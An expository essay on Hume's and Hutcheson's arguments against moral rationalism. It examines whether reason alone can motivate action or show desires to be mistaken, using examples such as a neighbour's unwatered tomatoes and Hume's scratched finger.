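# Hume on reason and morality, and whether desires can be judged by their fit with the world

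## The question and the terms it needs

David Hume (1711–1776), the Scottish philosopher and historian, argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that people do not tell virtue from vice by reason alone. He held that reason discovers what is true or false, and that desires and feelings are neither, so they cannot be mistaken in the way beliefs can. Hume was following Francis Hutcheson, who held that human beings have a "moral sense", a natural disposition to approve of some characters and actions and disapprove of others. Their opponents, the moral rationalists, thought that reason alone can discover right and wrong. Philosophers still disagree about this, and part of the debate is now about whether desires in general can be mistaken, as beliefs can, because they fail to match something in the world.

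Anna promises her neighbour to water his tomatoes while he is away. The week turns hot. She remembers the promise, knows that the plants will die without water, and has nothing else to do. If anyone asked, she would agree that the promise binds her. But she does not care, and she does not water them.

Most people would blame Anna, but it is harder to say whether she has made a mistake of reasoning. She has forgotten nothing, and she has no false belief about the tomatoes or the day her neighbour comes home. She is unusual, because moral judgments typically move people at least a little (*Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, entry on moral motivation, 2006), and some philosophers would doubt that a person so unmoved really believes she is under an obligation. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume drew the distinction the case depends on: "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and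 another to conform the will to it."

### Beliefs and desires

A belief is a state of taking something to be so. Anna believes that her neighbour returns on Sunday; if he returns on Saturday, her belief is false, and she should give it up when she sees his car. A desire, as philosophers use the word, is any state of wanting something to be so, from a craving to a faint wish that the bus would come. If the bus does not come, the wish is disappointed, but nobody would call it false. Many philosophers describe this difference as one of "direction of fit", a phrase this report examines in detail later.

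The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, or feel the urge to if she cannot. The thought of tea will please her and keep coming back, and tea will seem to her a good idea. Theories of desire differ over which of these effects matters most. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, describe two main conceptions. On the motivational conception, which they think most philosophers since Hume have taken for granted, to want tea is to be inclined to get it. On the evaluative conception, which goes back at least to Aristotle, to want tea is to see it as good in some way.

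How "desire" is defined affects how substantial a claim about desire is. PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* notes that the word often serves as a technical term for any state of mind that motivates. In that sense, it is uninformative to say that nobody acts without a desire. The claim becomes interesting only if "desire" means something more specific than whatever state of mind moved the person.

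Hume's own word was "passion", which he used more broadly than we do now, for desires, aversions and emotions, including some that a person barely feels. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he listed benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children among the calm desires, which people know more by their effects than by any sensation. A neighbour who waters the tomatoes without feeling anything may still be acting from a passion in Hume's sense.

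An instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means to something else. Hume's example is a merchant who wants to know the sum total of his accounts with someone so that he can pay what he owes. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for itself, as when a father wants his daughter to be happy and has no further purpose in wanting it. A desire can be of both kinds, since a woman can want to swim both because she enjoys it and because it helps her bad back. Instrumental desires depend on beliefs about what leads to what, and Hume thought that people lose these desires when they lose those beliefs. He wrote that if he discovers that an action will not bring about the good he was after, the action must become indifferent to him. Most of the controversy is about intrinsic desires because they do not depend on beliefs about means.

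### Reasons and rationality

Hume uses "reason" to name a faculty. Philosophers today talk more about reasons, in the plural, and use the word in two ways that are easy to confuse. Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), illustrate them with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce childhood obesity is a normative reason, a consideration that counts in favour of an action. If the minister introduces the tax for the sake of children's health, that fact is also her motivating reason, the consideration for which she acts. But if she is corrupt and introduces it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, his profit motivates her without justifying the tax. A motivating reason may also be something false, as when Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly thinks she has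 been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity is not a fact, let alone one that favours killing her.

Anna has no motivating reason to water the tomatoes, because she does not water them. Whether she has a normative reason depends on what normative reasons are. Alvarez and Way set out several accounts, two of which matter here. On a desire-based account, a fact is a reason for someone to do something when it helps explain why doing it would get her something she wants. For example, if Ronnie wants to dance and there will be dancing at a party, that gives him a reason to go. On a value-based account, the fact must help explain why the action would achieve something good. On the desire-based account, Anna may have no reason to keep her promise unless watering the plants serves some other desire of hers, such as a wish to stay on good terms with her neighbour.

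Calling a person irrational is different from criticizing her for not acting on a reason she had. Suppose that Lois is about to eat a piece of fish that, unknown to her, contains salmonella. There is a decisive reason for her not to eat it, yet she is not irrational if she does. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, take this example from the philosopher John Broome and distinguish two things that people may mean by "rational".

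Structural rationality is coherence among a person's own attitudes, whatever those attitudes are about. Someone who intends to shop for groceries today and believes she must get on her bicycle now to do so, but does not intend to get on it, is structurally irrational. An observer can tell this without knowing whether she needs groceries. Substantive rationality is responding properly to evidence, reasons or value. A man who stakes his life savings on a horse race may have coherent beliefs and intentions, but people still call him irrational because the reasons against the bet are so strong.

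Some philosophers reject the second use. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that Broome and T. M. Scanlon, among others, confine the word "rationality" to coherence and describe the gambler's failure in other terms. This restriction is much less popular among philosophers who study belief. Most of them assume that a person who believes in astrology against the evidence is irrational, however well that belief fits her other beliefs. There is no such agreement about desires, and it is an open question whether anything bears on a desire the way evidence bears on a belief.

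These terms divide the question about Anna into whether her attitudes clash and whether she fails in substantive rationality. If she knows that the promise binds her and wants nothing that watering the plants would bring, her attitudes need not clash. Her attitudes may clash if she also believes that, all things considered, she ought to get up and water the plants, since many philosophers think it incoherent to believe this and not intend to do it. She may also fail in substantive rationality, but only if the promise is a reason for her whatever she wants, and if responding to such reasons is part of being rational.

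### Three claims that go under Hume's name

Philosophers attach the word "Humean" to several claims, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

Hume claimed that people do not make moral distinctions, such as that between virtue and vice, by reason alone. He thought they need reason to find out the facts of a case and the effects of a practice, but he denied that the facts add up to a moral verdict without a response of feeling. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, it follows that purely rational beings without feelings or emotions, if there are any, could not understand the difference between virtue and vice. Hume's positive view, in *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, was that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of".

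In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, Rachel Cohon says that in making this claim, Hume denied both that people discover good and evil by reasoning and that an action's goodness consists in its being reasonable. She warns against also attributing to him the view that moral judgments are outbursts of feeling that can be neither true nor false. Hume allowed that some beliefs come from sources other than reason, such as sense perception, so a judgment that does not come from reason alone might still be true.

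The claim about motivation, usually called the Humean theory of motivation, is that no belief moves anyone to act without a separate desire. In *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2008) defends a strong version with two parts. First, action requires a desire and a suitable belief about means, but no other state of mind. Second, a person can reason their way to a new desire only if the premises already include a desire. On this view, Anna cannot reason from "I promised" to wanting to water the tomatoes. She could reason to it from a wish to keep her neighbour's friendship and the belief that dead tomatoes would end it.

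It is uncertain whether Hume himself held so strict a view. He wrote that reason alone can never be a motive to the will. But Cohon points to another passage of the *Treatise*, on the influence of belief, where Hume seems to allow that beliefs about coming pleasure and pain cause the passions that then move us. This is consistent with the first part of Sinhababu's theory, since these beliefs move us by producing desires. It is harder to reconcile with the second part, unless the step from belief to desire is something other than reasoning.

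The claim about intrinsic desires is that none of them can be contrary to reason. In a famous passage, Hume says it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He allowed people to call a passion unreasonable only when it depends on the supposed existence of something that does not exist, or when the person acting on it chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, he added, the fault strictly lies in the judgment and not in the passion. "Intrinsic desire" is a later term, and the claim as stated here restates his. It is still close to a default position. Verdejo (2020), in *Norms for pure desire*, describes a widespread and broadly Humean consensus that desires as such are free of rational constraints, and then examines whether it holds up.

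Not all of this claim can safely be attributed to Hume, either. Some readers think he held that reason requires people at least to take the known means to their ends. Others, Cohon reports, think he denied that reason makes any demands on action. Philosophers often credit him with the view that rationality in action consists entirely of finding and taking suitable means to one's ends, but *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* treats that attribution as doubtful.

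### How the claims come apart

Anna's case can show that the claim about moral distinctions is separate from the claim about motivation. Suppose she worked out by reason alone that promises bind, but this knowledge does not motivate her because she has no desire to do what is right. Anyone who describes her this way is a rationalist about moral knowledge and a Humean about motivation. A person can also combine the opposite views, holding that we know cruelty is wicked only because it revolts us, but that some beliefs can motivate us without the help of a desire. On this view, a man's belief that his tooth will ache tomorrow is enough by itself to send him to the dentist today.

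The most important position for judging desires is one on which the claim about motivation is true and the claim about intrinsic desires is false. Suppose a man wants his neighbour's dog to suffer for its own sake, not as revenge or to get quiet nights. A philosopher can agree that he would never hurt the dog without this desire, and that no belief could motivate him in its place, and still think the desire irrational. Similarly, a man who runs from a moth would not run without his fear, but the fear is still irrational. Hume would answer that the fear depends on a false judgment that the moth is dangerous, while the desire to see the dog suffer need not involve any false judgment. The disagreement is then about whether a desire can be irrational without depending on a false judgment, which is a separate question from what it takes to make somebody act.

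One can also think that reason alone shows the man's desire to be wicked, but that the desire is not irrational. Someone who thinks this accepts the claim about intrinsic desires and rejects the claim about moral distinctions. Someone else may reject the Humean theory of motivation, believing that the thought of duty alone can move a person to act, and still think that reason gives no grounds for criticising a man who would rather collect bus tickets than have friends.

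A fourth claim, that all normative reasons come from desires, often accompanies these three. *Moral Motivation*, an essay adapted from the book *Ethical Intuitionism*, calls it the Humean theory of reasons and argues against both it and the claim about motivation. The fourth claim concerns what justifies an action, so a person could accept that nobody acts without a desire and still insist that Anna has an excellent reason to water the tomatoes whether she wants to or not.

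Those who call themselves Humeans accept at least the claim about motivation, and many also accept the claim about intrinsic desires. Rationalists hold that reason can discover what is right, and often that the discovery can move a person unaided. Their tradition runs from Samuel Clarke, in the generation before Hume, to the essay just mentioned. Others hold that desires can be judged against value roughly as beliefs can be judged against fact. Allan Hazlett's 2024 book, which Gregory (2026) reviews in *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*, defends the idea that a desire, like a belief, can be accurate or inaccurate.

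## Hutcheson against the moral rationalists

Samuel Clarke (1675–1729), an English theologian, gave moral rationalism its best-known form in his Boyle Lectures. Hutcheson summarised Clarke's position in *An Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections* (1728) before criticising it. According to this summary, things stand in eternal and unchangeable relations to one another, and some actions fit these relations while others do not. God knows all the relations and guides his own conduct by them, and they ought to guide every other rational being too, whatever it has to gain or lose. Clarke thought that reason discovers this fitness much as it discovers the truths of mathematics. For him, Anna's promise makes it fitting that she water the tomatoes, and she can know this as surely as she knows a theorem.

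William Wollaston (1659–1724) held that actions, like sentences, can be true or false. In *The Religion of Nature Delineated* he claimed that anyone who acts as if something were so declares that it is so, "as plainly as he could by words". On his view, an action is wrong when it denies a truth. When Anna leaves the tomatoes to die, she falsely declares that she made no promise.

Tilley (2012), in *Exciting Reasons and Moral Rationalism in Hutcheson’s Illustrations upon the Moral Sense*, finds two claims in the moral rationalists' theories. One is that we approve of an action because of its fitness, or its agreement with truth or reason. The other is that we use our reason to approve of it. Hutcheson rejected both. He thought that we approve of actions because we believe they come from benevolence, and that approval is a pleasure we receive through a moral sense. We receive it without inference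 or choice, as we do the sweetness of a strawberry when we taste it.

Hutcheson had first published this theory in 1725. That year Gilbert Burnet, a chaplain to George I and a follower of Clarke, attacked it in letters to the *London Journal*. Burnet asked how anyone could know that the moral sense was not deceiving them, since an action may please us without being right. He also argued that because we approve of some of our feelings and condemn others, we must have a standard prior to all of them, which he thought could only be reason. He allowed that good actions please us, but held that the pleasure comes after reason has judged them good.

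John Balguy, another follower of Clarke, objected in 1728 that Hutcheson had made virtue arbitrary. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson* quotes, he complained that virtue would depend on instincts that God could have made quite different and could still reverse at any time. Balguy also asked whether God's own kindness is better than its opposite. If it is, he argued, there must be a reason, and that reason is the real foundation of morality. If there is no reason, God acts on a blind impulse.

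### Truths about robbery

Hutcheson replied to Burnet in *Illustrations upon the Moral Sense*, the second half of the 1728 volume, and added notes against Balguy in the third edition. He defined reason as our power of finding out true propositions, and asked what it could mean for an action to conform to truth.

Hutcheson believed that respect for property makes society happier, encourages industry, and will earn God's reward, while robbery disturbs society, discourages industry, and will bring God's punishment. All six statements agree with their objects in the same way. People can also state as many truths about villainy as about heroism. So this kind of agreement with truth cannot distinguish virtue from vice.

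Clarke could have accepted all of this, since he did not think an action is fitting merely because someone can describe it accurately. But he then has to say what other kind of agreement he means, and Hutcheson spends most of his treatise going through the candidates.

### Exciting reasons and the regress of ends

One candidate is that an action conforms to reason when there is a reason for it. Hutcheson thought that "the reason for an action" has two senses. An exciting reason is a truth about the action that moves someone to do it. For a man who loves luxury, the exciting reason for pursuing wealth is that it buys pleasures. A justifying reason is a truth about the action that wins our approval. The justifying reason for risking one's life in a just war is that it helps preserve one's honest countrymen. He claimed that exciting reasons presuppose affections (desires such as self-love and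 benevolence) and that justifying reasons presuppose a moral sense.

Hutcheson's exciting and justifying reasons do not quite match the motivating and normative reasons of present-day philosophy. Tilley argues that an exciting reason is a fact that moves a person insofar as she reasons well, so she can have one and fail to act on it through some lapse. This makes it a kind of normative reason, though one that depends on what she wants. Justifying reasons concern approval, which can be entirely separate from action. People approve of things done before they were born, and nobody thinks it virtuous to eat a bunch of grapes, though the pleasure of eating them is reason enough to do it.

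To show that exciting reasons presuppose affections, Hutcheson imagined asking a man why he wants wealth. The man says that wealth brings pleasure and ease. Asked why he wants pleasure, he can offer no further truth that moves him. He might say, correctly, that human nature contains a desire for happiness, but he is moved by the desire itself rather than by the truth that he has it. Hutcheson compared this with rhubarb, which people took as a medicine. It is true that rhubarb strengthens the stomach, but the stomach is strengthened by the rhubarb rather than by the proposition.

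An unselfish man's reasons also come to an end. He risks his life in war for his country, he serves his country because it is a valuable part of mankind, and he wants mankind to be happy for no further reason. If every end needed an exciting reason, people would want one thing for the sake of another in an infinite series. Hutcheson, following Aristotle, concluded that some ends are ultimate, and he held that we have these ends because of our affections. He thought there was more than one ultimate end. We want grapes without thinking of our total happiness, and we can want one person to be happy without first forming an idea of all mankind.

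Only part of this conclusion follows from the regress. Hutcheson's exciting reasons for wanting something show that it is a means to something else. There can be no such reason for an ultimate end, because a person wants an ultimate end for itself. As Tilley points out, Hutcheson's letters to the *London Journal* even defined an exciting reason as a truth showing that an action is apt to gratify some inclination, so exciting reasons presuppose inclinations by definition. The regress establishes that there are no exciting reasons for ultimate ends, but not that affection must supply those ends.

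Reasons for beliefs also run out. Someone asked why two things equal to a third are equal to each other can do little more than repeat the claim, but few people would conclude that he believes it out of affection. Clarke, who compared morals with mathematics, could say that we simply see that happiness is worth pursuing. Hutcheson would reply that nobody pursues happiness without desiring it. Clarke could agree, because seeing that happiness is worth pursuing might produce the desire.

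To rule this out, Hutcheson needs the further claim that no truth moves a person who doesn't already have a suitable desire, and he argues for it. Some writers had said that we pursue the public good because the happiness of many is a greater quantity than the happiness of one. Hutcheson answered that this truth will not move a man who cares nothing for others, just as the truth that a hundred stones are more than one will not make a man pile up stones if he has no desire for heaps.

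This is convincing for truths about quantity. But rationalists also appealed to truths about what is good, and here Hutcheson relied on a dilemma. If "good" means pleasant, the truth motivates only someone who cares about the pleasure of whoever would feel it. If it means morally good, and moral goodness is conformity to reason, we have to ask again what the reasons are. A rationalist can avoid the dilemma by saying that moral goodness needs no definition, and the regress is no argument against that.

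### What the argument was for

Even if exciting reasons presuppose affections, it follows only that people need affections in order to act, which leaves open whether they discover virtue by reason or by a sense. Scholars therefore disagree about why Hutcheson spent so long on the point. Aaron Garrett, who edited the *Essay*, thinks Hutcheson used the distinction between exciting and justifying reasons, among other tools, to attack Clarke and Wollaston by exposing a confusion in their appeals to reason.

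Tilley thinks the discussion of exciting reasons has a different main target. He doubts that Hutcheson wanted to show that virtue cannot consist in there being exciting reasons for an action. This would have been easy to show, since people have exciting reasons to do many things nobody admires, but Hutcheson does not say so in that discussion. Tilley also doubts that the discussion is merely a digression about motivation, because it fills more than a third of its section.

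On Tilley's reading, Hutcheson was mainly answering Burnet, who thought that reason can recommend an action, and lead us to do it, even when the action serves no desire we already have. This fits the text well, since Hutcheson introduces exciting reasons immediately after stating the demand for a standard prior to all affections, and he had first distinguished exciting from justifying reasons in a letter replying to Burnet. Tilley is unsure whether Clarke thought that moral perceptions move people by themselves, and he finds no evidence that Wollaston did.

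### Justifying reasons and the moral sense

The argument about justifying reasons bears directly on how we know virtue. The worst actions can be effective means to an end, so Hutcheson inferred that a reason that justifies an action must concern its ultimate end. He thought that we can no more give a reason for approving of the pursuit of the public good than for liking a pleasant fruit. If someone answers that God pursues the same end, we can ask why we approve of agreeing with God. If the answer is that God is our benefactor, we can ask why we approve of agreeing with benefactors. We can also approve of what does not benefit us, as when a criminal approves of his own just sentence.

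Hutcheson examined Clarke's word "fit" in the same way. Corn is fit to nourish people and arsenic is fit to poison them, and a malicious person can use this knowledge as well as a kind one. If "fit" means fit for some end, then cruelty is fit for making people miserable. Hutcheson also asked what an ultimate end could be fit for. A rationalist may answer that fitness is a simple idea, which nobody can define. Hutcheson replied that a simple idea must be the perception of some sense, so the rationalist has admitted a moral sense. But this reply depends on a theory of the mind, broadly John Locke's, in which reason works on simple ideas but never produces them. A rationalist who rejects that theory can hold that fitness is simple and that we know it by reason.

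In reply to Burnet's demand for a prior standard, Hutcheson agreed that we judge our affections, but he thought we do so by the moral sense. The moral sense is neither morally good nor evil, just as the sense of taste is neither sweet nor bitter. Reason can still correct our approvals. A compassionate person may think it cruel to punish a child, but once he works out the good the punishment will do, the same moral sense approves of it.

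This leaves the case of someone whose moral sense approves of malice. Hutcheson admitted that we would think this person's moral sense perverted and that they would think the same of ours. An observer with no moral sense could see that ours tends to make its owner happier, but not that it is morally better. Balguy's charge of arbitrariness is hardest to answer here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply open to Hutcheson, that the moral sense belongs to universal human nature and a benevolent God would never have given us the opposite one. Hutcheson himself argued that God does not act on blind impulse, because God knows his end and chooses the best means to it. He added that if willing an ultimate end without a prior reason were blind, Clarke's God would need a reason for willing what is fit, and then a reason for that. This is a fair answer to the charge of blindness,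 but it does not give Balguy the reason he asked for, one that would explain why kindness is better than malice without depending on anyone's approval of it.

### Hume's note on Wollaston

Hutcheson had several objections to Wollaston's claim that wrong actions declare falsehoods. On this view, an ungrateful man denies that his benefactor ever helped him. But we blame him less if we learn that he sincerely believes he was never helped. Wollaston also had to explain why, if both deny a truth, throwing away something of little value is not as bad as a great crime. He said that crimes grow with the importance of the truth. Hutcheson answered that the importance of a truth is just the amount of good or harm at stake, so the wrongness no longer lies in the falsehood.

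Hume attacked the same theory in a long note to the *Treatise*. He took it to mean that actions are wrong because they tend to cause false beliefs. Suppose someone looking through a window sees Hume with a neighbour's wife and concludes that she is Hume's own. If that mistake made the action wrong, Hume could have made it innocent by shutting the windows so that nobody saw. On this theory, a thief who climbs in quietly by a ladder also does nothing wrong, because people will either fail to notice him or see exactly what he is. People with a squint would be immoral, since they often seem to be greeting someone else.

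These examples are not entirely fair to Wollaston, because his maxim concerns what an action declares, and a man can declare a falsehood when nobody else is present. Hutcheson had already considered a version of the maxim that depends only on what an observer could correctly infer from the action, whether or not anyone does. He pointed out that nobody can correctly infer a falsehood from the action. We might infer that the agent has a false belief, but that conclusion would be true.

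Hume's charge of circularity applies whether or not anyone is watching. According to Wollaston, a man who uses another person's goods as his own declares that they are his, and this falsehood makes the act unjust. But the declaration is false only because the goods are someone else's property, and Hume thought that property makes no sense without a prior morality. Likewise, Anna's neglect denies that she promised only if we assume that people ought to keep their promises. Someone might say instead that people generally do keep them, so an observer would take the dead plants as a sign that there was no promise. Hume answered a parallel suggestion about gratitude by saying that an exception to a general rule is not criminal just because it is an exception. He then said he would grant that all immorality comes from falsehood in action if someone could tell him why such falsehood is immoral.

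### What Hume kept and what he changed

Hutcheson had made the complaint about circularity more briefly, pointing out that Wollaston's explanations already contained words such as "right", "obligation" and even "his". Hume also took the term "moral sense" and the comparison with the bodily senses from Hutcheson. Hutcheson had said that approval, like the pleasure of harmony or taste, is not a picture of anything outside us, and Hume compared virtue and vice to sounds, colours, heat and cold.

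Hume was stricter than Hutcheson about the word "reasonable". Hutcheson was willing to say that a man acts reasonably when he forms true opinions about the effects of his actions and chooses the action that best satisfies his affections. Hume said that actions cannot be reasonable or unreasonable, except in a loose way of speaking.

Hutcheson believed that God had implanted the moral sense, and that it approves of one quality, kind affection. In his section on the moral sense, Hume does not appeal to a benevolent creator. He thought it absurd to suppose a separate original instinct for each of our duties, and looked for a few general principles of the mind that would explain them. He also suspected that our sense of some virtues comes from human artifice.

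Hume also connected two arguments that Hutcheson had kept apart. Hutcheson argued that truths do not motivate us without affections, and that they do not win our approval without a moral sense. Hume used the point about motivation to argue that morality does not come from reason alone, since morality moves people to act and reason alone cannot.

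## Hume's arguments that reason does not supply moral distinctions

In Book 2 of the *Treatise*, in the section on the will, Hume argued that reason alone cannot move people to act. In Book 3, published nearly two years later, he used that conclusion against the moral rationalists and added new arguments. References such as 2.3.3.5 give the book, part, section and paragraph.

### Reason and the will

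Philosophers had long described good conduct as a victory of reason over passion. Hume thought that no such fight takes place, because reason by itself can neither start an action nor stop one. He argued for the first half of this claim as follows:

1. All reasoning either compares ideas, as in mathematics, or infers matters of fact from experience, chiefly causes and effects (2.3.3.2).
2. Comparing ideas never moves anyone to act, except by helping them to judge causes and effects (2.3.3.2).
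3. Knowing that one thing causes another never moves a person who is indifferent to both (2.3.3.3).
4. So reason alone never moves anyone to act (2.3.3.4).

Hume's merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes. If he no longer cared whether his business failed, the total would not matter to him.

In *If Not Non-Cognitivism, Then What?*, Pigden accepts the premise about indifference but denies the conclusion Humeans usually draw from it, that a belief can produce a new desire only by showing how to satisfy an old one. A man watching television who learns that there is beer in the fridge may start to want one, even if he didn't want beer before. He only needed to be disposed to want some on hearing that it was there. Pigden's best example is Thomas Hobbes, who at forty came upon Euclid's proof of Pythagoras's theorem, thought the theorem impossible, traced the proof back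 step by step and fell in love with geometry. Hobbes later wanted to square the circle, but not as a means to anything he had wanted before.

A Humean can answer that a disposition to acquire desires is not a belief either. Most people who follow the same proof come to share Hobbes's beliefs without acquiring his passion, so something besides belief must explain it. Pigden agrees that Hobbes had an unusual disposition. This reply defends the claim that belief is not enough to move us, but not the stricter claim that new desires come only from old ones. Hume may never have held the stricter view. He wrote that desire and aversion arise "from the prospect of pain or pleasure", and he did not mention a prior desire for pleasure.

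Hume went further in Book 3, where he said that reason can influence conduct in two ways, by showing us the means to an end or by exciting a passion when it informs us that "a proper object" of that passion exists (3.1.1.12). For example, a walker who infers from tracks that a bear is nearby becomes afraid and turns back. It seems odd to call her reasoning "perfectly inert", as Hume did four paragraphs earlier. *The Passions of David Hume*, the abstract of a talk, mentions another passage (1.3.10.3) where he allowed that mere ideas can sometimes motivate.

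Hume accepts that reason can be "the mediate cause of an action, by prompting, or by directing a passion" (3.1.1.16). A walker who infers from tracks that a bear is near is frightened because she fears injury, and a being without that fear could make the same inference and walk on. So when Hume calls reason "inert", he can only mean that reasoning does not move us without some contribution from our passions. That is a reasonable use of the word, but a rationalist could reply that if discovering a bear can prompt fear, perhaps discovering that an action is wrong can prompt an aversion to it.

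The second half of Hume's claim, that reason cannot stop an action, depends on the first. The whole argument is in 2.3.3.4:

1. Only a contrary impulse can resist the impulse of a passion.
2. If reason supplied a contrary impulse, that impulse could have moved the will when nothing opposed it.
3. Reason alone cannot move the will.
4. So reason alone cannot resist a passion.

Here Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He accepted that reasoning can end a desire. If someone longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and a friend convinces him that it is not, the longing stops (2.3.3.7). Reason and passion do not conflict in this case, because the longing depended on the belief. Brett and Paxman (2008), in *Reason in Hume’s Passions*, examine the related view that desires vanish when people believe they cannot be satisfied. They think this view would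 give reason more power than Hume's slave metaphor allows, and that it misdescribes grief, in which people go on wanting what they know to be impossible. Grief is a problem for the idea that our desires promptly follow our beliefs. But it is consistent with the claim that reason supplies no impulse of its own, and it even suggests that reasoning cannot change some passions.

### Passions as original existences

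Hume's next argument is about what passions are. He divided everything in the mind into impressions, which include sensations, emotions and desires, and ideas, which are the fainter copies of impressions that we use in thinking. The argument appears in Book 2 and again, more fully, in Book 3:

1. Reason is the discovery of truth or falsehood (3.1.1.9).
2. Truth and falsehood consist in agreement or disagreement with something else, as when an idea agrees with the thing it represents (2.3.3.5, 3.1.1.9).
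3. A passion is an "original existence", which copies and represents nothing (2.3.3.5).
4. So a passion cannot be true or false, and cannot be contrary to reason (2.3.3.5, 3.1.1.9).

In Book 3 Hume applied the same reasoning to acts of will and to actions.

The claim that a passion represents nothing looks false. Hume said that when he is angry he no more refers to any other object than when he is thirsty, or more than five feet tall. But people are angry with someone, and a desire for a pear is about a pear. Qu reports in *The Simple Duality* that Annette Baier called the passage "one very silly paragraph" and Robert Fogelin called it a disaster. The claim also seems to conflict with what Hume said elsewhere. Mattey points out in *Notes on Hume’s Treatise* that Hume took the object of pride to be oneself and the object of love to be another person.

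Qu defends Hume by distinguishing between being directed at something and representing it. For Hume, one thing represents another only if it resembles it and derives from it, roughly as a portrait does its sitter. A desire for a pear is directed at a pear but does not resemble one. Other scholars say that an idea of the pear accompanies the desire, and that only the idea represents the pear. On either reading, an unsatisfied desire need not involve a mistake. A woman who wants a pear when there are none in the house will be disappointed, but her idea of a pear may be accurate, and she need not believe that there is one in the house.

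Cottrell (2021), in *Representation and Copying in Hume’s Treatise and Later Works*, raises a harder problem from Hume's account of sympathy. A boy sees his friend trembling and forms an idea of her fear. The idea becomes livelier until he is afraid himself. His fear closely resembles the idea and was caused by it, and these are the usual marks of a copy for Hume. If copies represent, then this passion represents something.

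A Humean can give up the talk of copies and still conclude that passions cannot be true or false. The boy's fear is not a belief that his friend is afraid, and it would not be false if she had only been pretending. But the Humean then needs another explanation for that conclusion, and modern philosophers have tried to supply one with the idea of direction of fit.

This conclusion also falls short of showing that reason does not move us. A blush is neither true nor false, yet a man may blush because he believes that someone has caught him lying. Similarly, a belief might cause or remove a passion without contradicting it. At 3.1.1.10 Hume is careful to say that reason cannot immediately produce or prevent an action "by contradicting or approving of it". Rachel Cohon explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that, for Hume, we lose confidence in an opinion when we find it contrary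 to reason, but we cannot get rid of a passion in that way because there is nothing in it to refute. The argument therefore does little to show that reason is inert, and bears more directly on whether a desire can be mistaken.

### The scratched finger

People do call passions unreasonable, and Hume allowed this in two cases (Treatise 2.3.3.6). A man may fear a ghost that does not exist, or he may try to get what he wants by means that will not work. In both cases Hume blamed the judgment, not the passion.

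In the section's most famous examples, Hume said that it would not be contrary to reason for him to let the whole world perish sooner than have his finger scratched, to choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness, or to prefer what he admits is his own lesser good to his greater. The first preference is monstrously selfish and the second absurdly generous, but Hume treated them alike. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his point is that reason by itself cannot distinguish between the choices. He was not recommending any of them. We can still condemn the man who would let the world perish, but our condemnation comes from feeling.

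The preference for a lesser good has troubled readers more than the others, because the man who has it seems at odds with himself. Hume explained that a trivial good may in some circumstances produce the stronger desire, just as a one-pound weight can lift a hundred pounds if it is in the right position. Lecture notes from the University of Texas raise the question of whether this fits with his claim that the prospect of pleasure always gives rise to a passion. It does, as long as the prospect of the greater pleasure produces some desire, even a weak one.

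But explaining how people come to have such preferences does not show that the preferences are rational, since we can also explain how people fall into fallacies. Hume has to rely on his claim that a preference contains no judgment. The man who prefers the lesser good does not believe that it is the greater, so he believes nothing false. This answers anyone who thinks that irrationality is always a kind of factual error, but not someone who thinks that a person's attitudes can be incoherent even when all of that person's beliefs are true.

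### Calm passions

If reason never governs us, it is puzzling that it so often seems to. In *Hume’s (Ad Hoc?) Appeal to the Calm Passions*, Qu gives the example of a student who reluctantly stays in to revise for a test instead of going to a party. She seems to feel a desire to go and no desire to revise, so reason appears to have overridden her desire.

Hume would say that she does have a desire to revise, or at least to do well, but that it is a calm one. He thought that some real passions "produce little emotion in the mind" (2.3.3.8), including instincts such as benevolence and a general appetite for good. Reasoning is calm too, so people who do not look closely mistake these passions for reasoning. What we call strength of mind is the habit of letting calm passions prevail over violent ones (2.3.3.10). A calm passion need not be weak. Hume thought that a passion often becomes calm because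 it has become a settled principle of action and no longer meets resistance, and that a good which excites us when near may produce only a calm desire when far off.

One could object that Hume has invented these passions to save his theory, since no case could count against it if he may suppose an unfelt desire wherever reason appears to move somebody. Barry Stroud suggested defining a desire as whatever state disposes a person to act once she sees how to reach an end. By that definition, the student has a desire to revise. Qu objects that this makes the theory trivial, since a rationalist could accept the definition and say that some desires are states of reason.

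Qu prefers to defend Hume's claim as an empirical one. Hume said that calm passions produce little emotion rather than none, so a careful observer might notice them. Some students in this position report a faint wish to stay in. Hume admired people with delicate perceptions, and retold the story from *Don Quixote* of two men who could taste a trace of iron and leather in a barrel of wine. Qu also argues that a well-established general principle can survive some apparent counterexamples, particularly if it explains a great deal with few assumptions.

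The defence seems right about the student. If she will be upset to fail and pleased to do well, these are signs of a desire that do not depend on her having revised. But the defence can be no stronger than the general principle, and people like Hobbes, whose desires grew out of a proof, are some evidence against its strictest version.

### From motivation to morals

Book 3 opens with the argument for which Hume had been preparing:

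1. Morals excite passions, and produce or prevent actions (3.1.1.5–6).
2. Reason alone does neither (3.1.1.6, relying on 2.3.3).
3. "An active principle can never be founded on an inactive" (3.1.1.7).
4. So the rules of morality are not conclusions of our reason (3.1.1.6).

Hume argued that morals influence us, since we would otherwise be wasting our time teaching them. He added that, in common experience, people often avoid an action because they think it unjust or do one because they think it their duty.

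"Morals" could mean moral facts or moral judgements. If Anna had forgotten her promise to water the tomatoes, she would still have been obliged to water them, but the obligation would not have affected her. Hume's evidence concerns what people think, so his argument must be about judgements. It therefore concerns how people come to judge an action wrong, and leaves open what makes the action wrong.

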